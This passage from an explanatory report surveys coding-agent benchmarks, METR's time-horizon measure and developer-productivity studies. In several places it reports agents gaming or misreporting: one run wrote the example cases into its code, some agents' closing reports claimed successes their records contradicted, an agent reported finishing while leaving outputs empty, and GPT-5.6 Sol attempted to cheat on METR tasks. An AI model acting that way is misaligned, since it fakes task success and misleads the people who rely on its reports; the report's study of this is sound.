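| SWE-2 | 92.8% | 27.3% | 73.0% | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 88.3% | 21.5% | 68.5% | 44.2% | 17.7% |

On the older Terminal-Bench, less than 5 points separate the five models with scores, and SWE-2 comes first. On the newer version, the scores span 36 points and SWE-2 is second from last. Models with similar scores on an easy test can therefore differ widely in ability. All five models are also within 7 points of each other on DeepSWE, which calls for larger patches than the first FrontierCode did. Their close scores are weak evidence that Kimi K3 is nearly as good at programming as GPT-6 Astra.

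Other tests set longer tasks. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes 34 tasks that agents have up to 20 hours each to complete, such as rewriting the version-control program git in another programming language. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 65.5% in June 2026 on APEX-SWE, whose tasks include building and connecting systems. Claude Opus 4.8, released less than two weeks earlier, had scored 45.3%.

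### Building an application from a description

Vibe Code Bench is the closest of these tests to what a person who can't program would want. The agent gets a short specification for a web application and has up to five hours or 1,000 turns to build it. An automated user then clicks through the application, which earns credit for each test in which at least 90% of the steps work. The nine recent models that Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) selected from the October leaderboard in *The Customer Is the Builder* scored between 86.2% and 92.4%.

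These percentages are averages over tests, not the share of applications that work completely. If an application had 20 tests and each passed independently with probability 0.92, all 20 would pass only 19% of the time. Failures tend to cluster in the same applications, so the share that work completely is probably higher than 19%, but it could still be well below 92%. The benchmark supplies a prepared environment, which removes some of the setup work, and it doesn't test security or whether the application keeps running.

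The Craft suite, a public project to recreate 12 commercial programs, including Photoshop, Excel and AutoCAD, shows that agents can now produce code very quickly, but that the amount of code is a poor measure of its quality. Malo and colleagues found that the project grew to 2.6 million lines of code and 11,760 commits (saved sets of changes) in 12 days. At least 61% of the commits list an AI tool as co-author. Under the instructions in each repository, agents are to work on their own and consult a human only about licensing, publishing or secrets. By the project's own assessment, nine of the programs are in alpha, an early test stage, and the other three are less advanced. Its median estimate of the programs' readiness for real work is 50%. Hundreds of outside programmers also proposed changes, so the agents were not working without programmers.

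### What maintainers would accept

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied whether maintainers would accept code that had passed tests. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers of three SWE-bench projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The patches addressed 95 tasks and came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

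The maintainers reviewed the patches as they would any contribution, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, all of which had previously been merged, and accepted only 68% of them, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

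Even after this adjustment, maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that had passed the tests. On average, the maintainers' scores for the models were 24 points lower than the automatic grader's. Some rejections were about quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Others were more serious, because the patch broke something else or failed to solve the issue. GPT-5 was considerably weaker on code quality than the Claude models.

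The study was lenient in one respect, because METR told the maintainers to ignore a lack of tests, which they would normally require. But it was harsh in giving the agents only one attempt, since human contributors can revise a patch after a critical review. METR says better prompting might fix many of the problems and doesn't claim to have found a fundamental limit on what the models can do.

The maintainer study grew out of an earlier comparison between automatic scoring, in which a program runs tests, and holistic scoring, in which a person judges the whole contribution. In that comparison, METR's own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks. The human solutions to those tasks changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the maintainer study. The later study is the stronger evidence because it used real maintainers, five models and a human baseline, but it provides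 little evidence about large changes. METR also tried a more lenient holistic measure, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. The models' scores were again roughly half their test scores, so the result doesn't depend on maintainers rejecting nearly finished work over a detail.

### Whether newer models have closed the gap

The newest model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The best evidence about later models comes from FrontierCode, a benchmark meant to automate a maintainer's judgement. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, for which maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote 150 tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each. Maintainers list blockers, which are criteria a contribution must meet before it can be merged, and other criteria that only improve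 it. Some criteria are ordinary tests. Others limit which files the agent may change, or have a language model review the style. The grader also runs the agent's own tests on the old, faulty code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there hasn't detected the fault.

On FrontierCode, a solution that misses any blocker scores zero, and one that meets them all earns a weighted share of the available points. In one task, the agent has to send all of a program's warning messages through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The user would see the same text, but if someone later changed the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line would end up there. That is a reasonable objection, but the whole solution scores zero for a problem that a maintainer could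 explain in one comment and a human contributor could fix in a minute.

In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score on the 100 hardest tasks, 34.3%. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6% on the equivalent set in version 1.1. The versions aren't strictly comparable, partly because version 1.1 gives zero to any run that looked up the solution online (Epoch AI, *FrontierCode 1.1*). Even so, a rise of 20 points in about four months suggests that maintainers would accept newer models' code more often.

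Claude Opus 5.5 scores 45.5% on version 2.0, which has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. An attempt scores zero unless it clears every blocker, and at most 100% if it does, so Claude Opus 5.5 produces mergeable code in at least 45.5% of attempts. The true share may be noticeably higher. The standard may also be stricter than the one projects apply in practice, because in 80% of the tasks Cognition's reference solution differs from the code the project merged.

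Cognition has a commercial interest in these results, but its own SWE-2 had one of the steepest drops of any model tested, from 50.0% on version 1.1 to 23.9% on version 2.0.

Prompting may explain part of the improvement. When OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on version 1.1, it added instructions to reuse existing code, follow the project's conventions and avoid unrelated changes. OpenAI says it didn't tune these instructions for the benchmark, and they resemble the ones in its Codex harness. But they address several of the problems that maintainers complained about in METR's study, which fits METR's guess that prompting would help.

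The Ruby on Rails project, which maintains another web framework, found a similar gap between code that works and code its own developers would have written. Each task in its benchmark has a Rails feature that the ideal solution would use. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 passed 58 of 63 runs but found the intended feature unprompted in only 26. Code that reinvents an existing feature can pass every test, but the project then has to maintain two versions of the same feature.

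The gap has therefore narrowed since METR's study but remains. A current agent will usually produce working code for a small, clearly described bug. On hard tasks, the chance that a maintainer would accept the code unchanged is closer to even. Nobody appears to have repeated METR's blind review with the models of late 2026.

### Requirements that no example shows

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests how well coding agents build or improve other agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. In the ten tasks that start from scratch, the coding agent gets a written requirement and two example cases. It can submit its work repeatedly for a score and feedback on those examples. The testers then freeze the finished agent and run it on six cases the coding agent never saw. All the finished agents in a task family use the same underlying model, so differences in their scores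 reflect how well the coding agent built them.

Eleven of the 50 runs scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples by the end of development, but averaged only 9.9 on the held-out cases. One of them had written the two example cases into its code. Selecting the runs with the highest development scores exaggerates the drop, because some of those scores will have been lucky. But when Wang and colleagues rebuilt all ten products with more time allowed per case, the average still fell from 70.3 on the examples to 31.5 on the held-out cases, and it fell on every task.

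The held-out cases test only things that the written requirement states but the two examples don't demonstrate, so unstated requirements don't explain the failures. The agents worked to satisfy the examples and neglected parts of the text. In eight of ten runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro added features to an existing product, the final version still broke a requirement that the feedback had named as broken.

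In a small trial on two tasks, giving the agent two examples instead of none raised the average score by about 30 points, but giving it four instead of two didn't help on one task and lowered the score on the other. Asking the agent to write extra cases and test its product from start to finish made little clear difference.

Someone who can't read code would have trouble noticing any of this. A review of the source code gave products that scored zero almost the same marks as products that scored above zero. In one task, the coding agent extended OpenWiki, a documentation tool. Its version ran without errors and reported that it had finished, but left four of the five required kinds of output empty in every held-out case. The coding agents' closing reports were more reliable, although in 6 of 42 the agents claimed successes that their own records contradicted.

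The main experiment used GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, two DeepSeek models and a small Qwen model, so it doesn't show how GPT-6 or the current Claude models would do. Results also varied widely between runs. GPT-5.6 Sol built one product three times under the same conditions and scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5. The averages are more reliable than any single score, and they are low enough that better luck wouldn't have changed the overall conclusion.

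FrontierCode 2.0 includes a group of criteria, which Cognition calls "thoroughness", that test requirements nobody wrote down. For example, a prompt might describe a fault in one part of a program when a neighbouring part has the same fault, and a solution that repairs only the first fails. A good programmer would look for the second without being told. On average, models do worse on version 2.0 than on 1.1, but the tasks also involve 67% more files, so the drop can't be attributed to the thoroughness criteria alone. Agents in AgentSWE overlooked requirements that the customer had written down, which is a further reason to doubt that they would reliably meet unwritten ones.

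### How much code AI now writes

Most code at AI companies is private, so outsiders can't count how much of it AI wrote. Lu and colleagues, writing for one such company, say AI-generated code is becoming "the dominant path to production" but don't give a percentage. The best independent counts cover public code. Malo and colleagues found 16.5 million public GitHub commits credited to an AI tool in September 2026, about 20 times as many as a year earlier. Claude Code accounted for 87% of them.

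That number is a count, not a share, and it could be too low or too high. Many programmers use AI without leaving a credit line, and copied repositories make the same commit appear more than once. Some of the twentyfold growth may come from tools that now add the credit automatically.

A company's own figure for the share of its code written by AI would also need careful reading, because it measures only who produced the text. A programmer who designs a feature, splits it into ten steps, has an agent write each one and rejects half of the attempts can truthfully say that AI wrote 100% of the code, and so can someone who typed one sentence and did nothing else. The figure also leaves out how much of the code survived review and how much someone had to rewrite a month later. If agents write longer code than people do for the same job, as some of METR's maintainers complained, a share measured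 in lines will rise without any more work getting done.

The evidence is thinnest on long-term upkeep. Malo and colleagues cite research by He and colleagues (2026) in which projects that adopted an AI coding tool sped up at first, but their code became more complex and stayed that way. Complex code is harder for both agents and people to change safely. An agent could therefore do well on every benchmark described here and still produce a program that gets more expensive to fix each year.

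## Measuring agents by the length of the tasks they complete

Scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare. The same model can score far higher on one version of Terminal-Bench than on the next, and a reader can't tell from either score how difficult the work was. METR tries to put agents on a single scale by using the time a human expert takes to complete a task as the measure of its difficulty. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in expert time, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

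### From human times to a horizon

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, describes a suite of 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Each task is self-contained, with its own instructions and a program that scores the result.

METR then pays professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) explains that METR typically collects about four attempts per task and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If three people succeeded in one, two and four hours, METR would multiply the times and take the cube root, which gives two hours. (The ordinary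 average would be 2 hours 20 minutes.) METR has no usable human times for 29% of the tasks, so it uses an expert's estimate for those.

Next, the agent attempts each task six to eight times, and METR checks the runs for cheating. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat.

The last step is to fit a curve. METR assumes that an agent's success rate falls along an S-shaped logistic curve as the logarithm of the human time increases. METR (2026) sets out the formula in a note on its modelling assumptions. In a slightly rearranged form, the probability *p* that an agent succeeds at a task that takes a person time *t* is

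*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and β determines how steeply success falls with length. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half. METR's software finds the values of *h* and β that make the agent's actual successes and failures most likely. Many of the tasks are variations on each other, so a task from a large family of similar ones gets less weight.

Solving the formula for *t* gives the horizon at any other success rate:

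*t* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

The term in the first bracket is 1/4 for the 80% horizon. METR gets a 95% confidence interval by repeating the fit many times on random samples of the task families, tasks and attempts.

### Claude Opus 4.6 as an example

Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. The first is about ten times the second, or 3.4 doublings. Over that range the odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:1, so each doubling of task length reduces the odds by about a third. Equivalently, the log-odds fall by 0.41 per doubling, which corresponds to a β of about 0.59.

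A three-hour task is two doublings shorter than a 12-hour one, and the formula predicts that Claude Opus 4.6 will succeed at it about 70% of the time. It predicts 60% for a six-hour task and 40% for a 24-hour one. Success therefore declines gradually with length, and an agent with a 12-hour horizon may still fail a three-hour task.

Applied mechanically, the formula would give a 99% horizon of about 19 seconds, but METR doesn't publish such figures. In a note on the measure's limitations, one of its main authors estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty (METR, 2026).

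Even the 80% horizon is less reliable than it looks, because the curve has only two adjustable parameters and has to fit short and long tasks at once. METR tested this by altering Claude Opus 4.6's record so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered record was strictly better than the real one, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled. A few failures on very easy tasks had made the curve shallower and widened the gap between the two horizons. The gap was smaller for GPT-5, for which *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes on METR's original suite.

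### Growth since 2019

The table shows how the 50% horizon has grown.

| Model | Year | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | a few seconds at most | – |
| GPT-4 (first version) | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 5 minutes | 3–10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes–1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
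| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

The figures from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 date from January 2026. In March, METR corrected a modelling mistake that had made the curves too shallow, which inflated recent models' 50% horizons. The correction lowered those horizons by up to 20%, which is small compared with the intervals. The intervals for neighbouring models also overlap, so the table is better evidence of growth over several years than of which of two neighbouring models has the longer horizon.

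METR estimates the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the leading models' horizons against their release dates. The estimate depends on which years the line covers and which tasks are in the suite.

| Models included | Original suite (170 tasks) | Newer suite (228 tasks) | Growth per year at the newer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
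| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Growth was slower before 2023, so the estimated doubling time is shorter when the trend line starts later. A line that starts in 2019 gives about seven months. Starting in 2023 gives 4.3 months on the newer suite (131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161), and starting in 2024 gives about three months (89 days, for which METR gives no interval). The later starting points are more relevant to the current pace, but they leave fewer models to fit, and the newest models have the least certain horizons.

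Epoch AI also found a clear acceleration in several measures of AI capability, apparently beginning with the reasoning models of 2024, which work through a problem in text before answering. It cautions that the speed-up may not extend to tasks where correctness is harder to check. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the updated trend, puts the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth per year, but warns that this could be an artefact of the tasks METR chose.

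### How much depends on the human times

The human times are noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of its own estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are especially likely to be too long, which inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest models. One way of correcting for this lowers those horizons by about 30%, though METR says the reduction could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. When METR capped every task at eight hours, recent models' 50% horizons fell by only 10–15%.

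Leaving out failed attempts has the opposite effect. If someone gives up after six hours, the task would probably take them longer than that, but METR's average ignores the attempt. METR replies that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. A late-November reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. The corrections for noise and failed attempts are similar in size and work in opposite directions, so together they give no strong reason to think the published horizons are mostly too high or too low.

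The doubling time is more certain than any single horizon. METR's tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, so a twofold or threefold error makes little difference to the slope. If every horizon were twice as long as it should be, the whole line would move up and the doubling time would stay the same. In ErnestScribbler's calculations, a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

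An error that grew with task length would be more serious. Tom Cunningham, who works at METR, has pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no measured human times. If METR consistently over- or underestimates those times, it could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025. ErnestScribbler raises a related possibility, that METR's stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, and has asked METR for the data to check this.

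Equal multiples of human time may not represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian refitted the data for 26 AI models, using a flexible curve to relate human time to difficulty. They found that difficulty for AI barely increases between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks but rises steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than the standard method did. They don't dispute the exponential growth.

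### How much depends on the choice of tasks

METR considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty, ahead of the statistics. For example, when it changed its suite of tasks in January, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and the doubling time for the period since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It regards the new suite as an improvement and notes that most of the new estimates lie within the old confidence intervals.

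A few tasks can greatly change one model's measured horizon. About 15% of the suite is public, and without those tasks Claude Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Removing them changes most models' horizons by only 5–10%. Almost all of Claude Opus 4.6's drop comes from RE-Bench, a group of five machine-learning research tasks. It always succeeded at one that involved training a small chatbot, which Claude Opus 4.5 had never solved. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the newer model on the public tasks. METR notes that the model is also unusually good at other optimisation tasks, and treats the result as a sign of how noisy the measure is.

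Critics also worry that test designers favour tasks suited to AI. The METR author partly agrees, noting that designers mostly write tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two, and that developers can use any task a program can score for reinforcement learning. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would have to build more realistic training environments than the AI companies do, which the author calls hard. The author responds that the tasks were chosen to measure a long-run rate of improvement, which needs less precision than measuring the horizon of any particular model.

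### The ceiling at 16 hours

To estimate an agent's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks the agent can do and some it can't. The January suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, none longer than 30 hours, and METR timed people on only five of them. When an agent solves some of the hardest tasks, too few failures are left to show where its success rate drops, so the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve relating success rate to task length. Reasonable alternative curves changed Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5.

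The upper end of that model's interval, 66 hours, is more than twice the length of the longest task. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, although she works at METR. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes another METR researcher, David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

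METR has responded to the shortage of long tasks by adding more. The January update raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which lowered the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. A few weeks later, METR (2026) described even the expanded suite as nearly saturated. In September, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release using five difficult tasks instead of the suite, including a restricted version of a public contest in AI research and an exercise in judging conceptual arguments.

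Adding longer tasks may not be enough. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that most jobs that take people more than 16 hours aren't fully self-contained, so a horizon based on self-contained tasks becomes less informative about practical effects. METR could use AI judges to estimate how hard tasks are, or observe real work, but many of these measures would not be in human hours.

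*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a new measurement that METR published on 20 November 2026, which includes much longer tasks than the earlier ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks of about a human work week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months. The task length is well above the old 16-hour limit, and the doubling time is close to the recent trend. However, Faisal also reports that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so the suite can measure longer tasks but its human times are still a weakness.

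The update also covers work that a program can't score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's reporting, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. On the design task, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain difficult to establish, and with so few tasks it would be premature to calculate a doubling time for judgement.

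### What a horizon leaves out

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human two hours, and an agent that succeeds at them is typically several times faster. For longer tasks, METR has in mind work such as debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only in light of the previous ones. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them up, so solving them all would not give an agent a longer horizon.

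The human in the comparison is also new to the job. METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who has maintained the same program for years might finish an equivalent change much sooner, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily replace a day of that person's work. A 50% horizon doesn't settle which jobs are worth delegating either. According to the METR author, some tasks need a success rate above 98% before automating them makes sense, especially where mistakes are costly and hard to spot. (Whether an agent's failures fall on the same tasks each time is a separate matter.)

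Horizons differ greatly between fields. When METR applied the method outside software, it found similar exponential growth and a similar horizon in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer use that depends on reading the screen. At that ratio, an agent with a two-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of one to three minutes in computer use. The comparison dates from 2025, and computer use has improved considerably since then, so the ratio may have changed. Even within software, length doesn't always predict difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although price should be a decent guide to how long a job takes. The METR author doesn't know why.

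METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, and its original study found that agents did worse on the messier ones. The tasks have clear instructions and a definite end, and none involves going back and forth with a person. This makes very long horizons hard to interpret. An agent with a three-year horizon might be able to do a three-year project alone, or only with regular feedback from a manager.

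Figures from inside AI companies suggest that models do much worse on ordinary work than on tidy tasks. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on the real tasks its employees give them than on the easier, checkable tasks in METR's original suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google to estimate 80% horizons for research work at both companies. Faisal gives the results as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long.

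Naam took those longer horizons from a conversion of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, rather than from direct measurements by METR. Some of the gap may therefore come from the conversion. Some of the tasks that employees assign may also be impossible, an objection that Naam discusses. But when METR tried different curves for Claude Opus 4.6, the model's 80% horizon varied by a factor of only about two. The conversion's error would have to be far larger than that to explain a 33-fold difference on its own.

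## Whether test results turn into useful work

An agent can be useful at work by making a person faster or by delivering a whole job that a client would pay for. An agent that scores well on benchmarks may do neither, because the person may spend the time saved on checking and repairing its work, and the client may reject the result. Researchers call the change in a person's speed or output caused by AI "uplift", and estimate it by comparing work with and without AI. To test whether agents can deliver whole jobs, researchers give them commissions that professionals have already completed and compare the results.

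### The trial in which AI slowed programmers down

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. Fortune reported that the developers expected AI to speed them up. They listed tasks they planned to do in projects they already knew, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. METR then compared how long the tasks took. Without random assignment, developers might use AI mainly on the easiest tasks, which would make it look more helpful than it is.

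Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. On average, the developers thought AI had saved them about a fifth of their time when it had added about a fifth, an error of 40 percentage points.

The trial is weak evidence about current agents because it covered a small group of people using the tools of early 2025. But leading models already solved around half of SWE-bench Verified at the time, so the trial shows that people can work more slowly with AI even when models get respectable benchmark scores. It also gives good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

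### Why the follow-up probably understates the gain

METR began a larger experiment in August 2025 and published the results the following February. In it, 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories (METR, 2026). METR again randomly chose which tasks the developers could use AI for, but paid them $50 an hour instead of $150.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Equivalent speed |
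|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 times |
| Returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 times |
| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 times |

The estimate for the returning developers changed from a slowdown to a speed-up in less than a year, but both of the newer intervals include zero. METR considers the newer data unreliable because of who took part and which tasks they submitted.

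By late 2025, many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, and some declined to join the study. Of those who joined, 30–50% told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand.

Holding back such tasks makes AI look less useful than it is. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI, and that AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three. Across all ten, AI saves 5.5 of the 20 hours, or about 28%. If the developer submits only the first seven, the measured saving will be only 5%.

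For this reason, METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speed-up. Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI. If the unfinished tasks were the slowest, that would hide some of AI's benefit too. But other problems could make the estimate either too high or too low. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken, and some said the quality of their work differed between the two conditions.

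*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) examines how large the bias might be. The speed-up was 6% across the whole sample, 12% for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and an estimated 25% for the developer who gained most. If half of the tasks and developers were missing, and the missing ones resembled the most favourable cases in the data, TFD estimates that the speed-up would be about 20%.

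TFD presents this as a rough exercise that leans towards large gains. The gains could be even larger, though, because the missing tasks could be more extreme than any in the sample. The developer who avoided 20-hour tasks expected AI to save 90% of the time on them. METR concludes that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much more.

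METR has suggested shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and a return to fixed tasks that developers don't choose themselves. It has also considered assigning each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. This would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but would probably deter even more of those who are enthusiastic about AI.

### What technical workers say they gain

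Surveys don't require persuading people to work without AI, but they depend on people's own estimates. In May, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, respondents gave median answers between 1.4 and 2 times.

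AI can speed up work much more than it raises the work's value. METR gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. In a 40-hour week, that is four hours on the website and 36 on everything else. Without AI, the same output would have taken 36 + 4 × 30 = 156 hours, so the academic can truthfully report working 3.9 times as fast. But if the website isn't important, the week's work may be worth little more than before.

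Even the value figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and they may have had unusually strong views on AI. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It found public results of the work for two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

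Respondents' memories of the previous year raise the same doubt. The median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's trial was measuring a slowdown. The survey covered a much wider group of people, so both results could be correct. But a threefold speed-up would mean tasks took 67% less time, and even the most favourable end of the interval for METR's returning developers is a 38% reduction. Newer tools and the tasks missing from the experiment may explain part of that gap, but it would be unwise to treat the survey's figure as a measurement.

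### Why faster coding speeds up a project by less

Programmers also have to find out what users need, agree on a design, review one another's code, test it and release it. The article *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* argues that requirements, review and testing still limit how quickly teams deliver software. If coding takes up a share *c* of a project's time and AI makes it *s* times as fast, the whole project becomes

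1 / ((1 − *c*) + *c*/*s*)

times as fast, provided that the other work takes as long as before. This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists originally used to calculate how much a faster part speeds up a whole computation.

Suppose a project takes ten weeks, four of them spent coding. If AI makes coding three times as fast, the coding takes about 1.3 weeks and the whole project about 7.3, so the project is only about 1.36 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would take six weeks. The table shows the result for other assumed shares of project time spent coding.

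| Share of time spent coding | Coding 1.22 times as fast | 3 times | 10 times | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.04 | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 1.08 | 1.36 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 80% | 1.17 | 2.14 | 3.57 | 5.00 |

The gain is smaller still if AI creates extra work elsewhere. Suppose review and testing normally take three weeks of the ten-week project, but now take four because agents write more code or make mistakes that are harder to spot. The project then takes 8.3 weeks and is only 1.2 times as fast. METR's maintainer study found that code can pass its tests and still need a lot of work before a project would accept it. DORA, a research programme on software delivery, has linked AI adoption to both higher throughput and greater instability.

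The calculation can also be too pessimistic. Agents can write tests, review code and draft specifications, which would speed up the other parts of the project. A programmer can work on a second project while an agent works on the first, so a team may finish more projects a year even if each takes nearly as long as before. The same reasoning applies to estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research, where writing code is only part of the work.

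### Testing agents on whole freelance projects

If an agent could do a whole job alone, its speed would matter less, because nobody would have to work alongside it. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested whether agents can do this with 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. The projects, which include animations, architectural plans, product designs, games and data analyses, represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, for which the freelancers charged about $144,000. The median time was 11.5 hours and the median cost was $200, while the averages were 28.9 hours and about $633.

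The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI, built the index. They bought 550 samples of past work from 358 experienced freelancers and removed the samples that were incomplete or unsuitable for testing. For each remaining project, the agent gets the client's brief and the files the freelancer used, and produces its own version. Human evaluators then compare that version with the freelancer's.

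The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's, so that a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that an agent could satisfy every item and still deliver work that looked amateurish. They switched to an overall judgement by majority vote of three evaluators. ShellBench's checklist had the opposite problem, failing hundreds of attempts that had found the right restaurant.

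Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators. Evaluators will agree most of the time if nearly every attempt is obviously bad, so this figure is less impressive than it sounds. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects.

### How far the automation rate has risen

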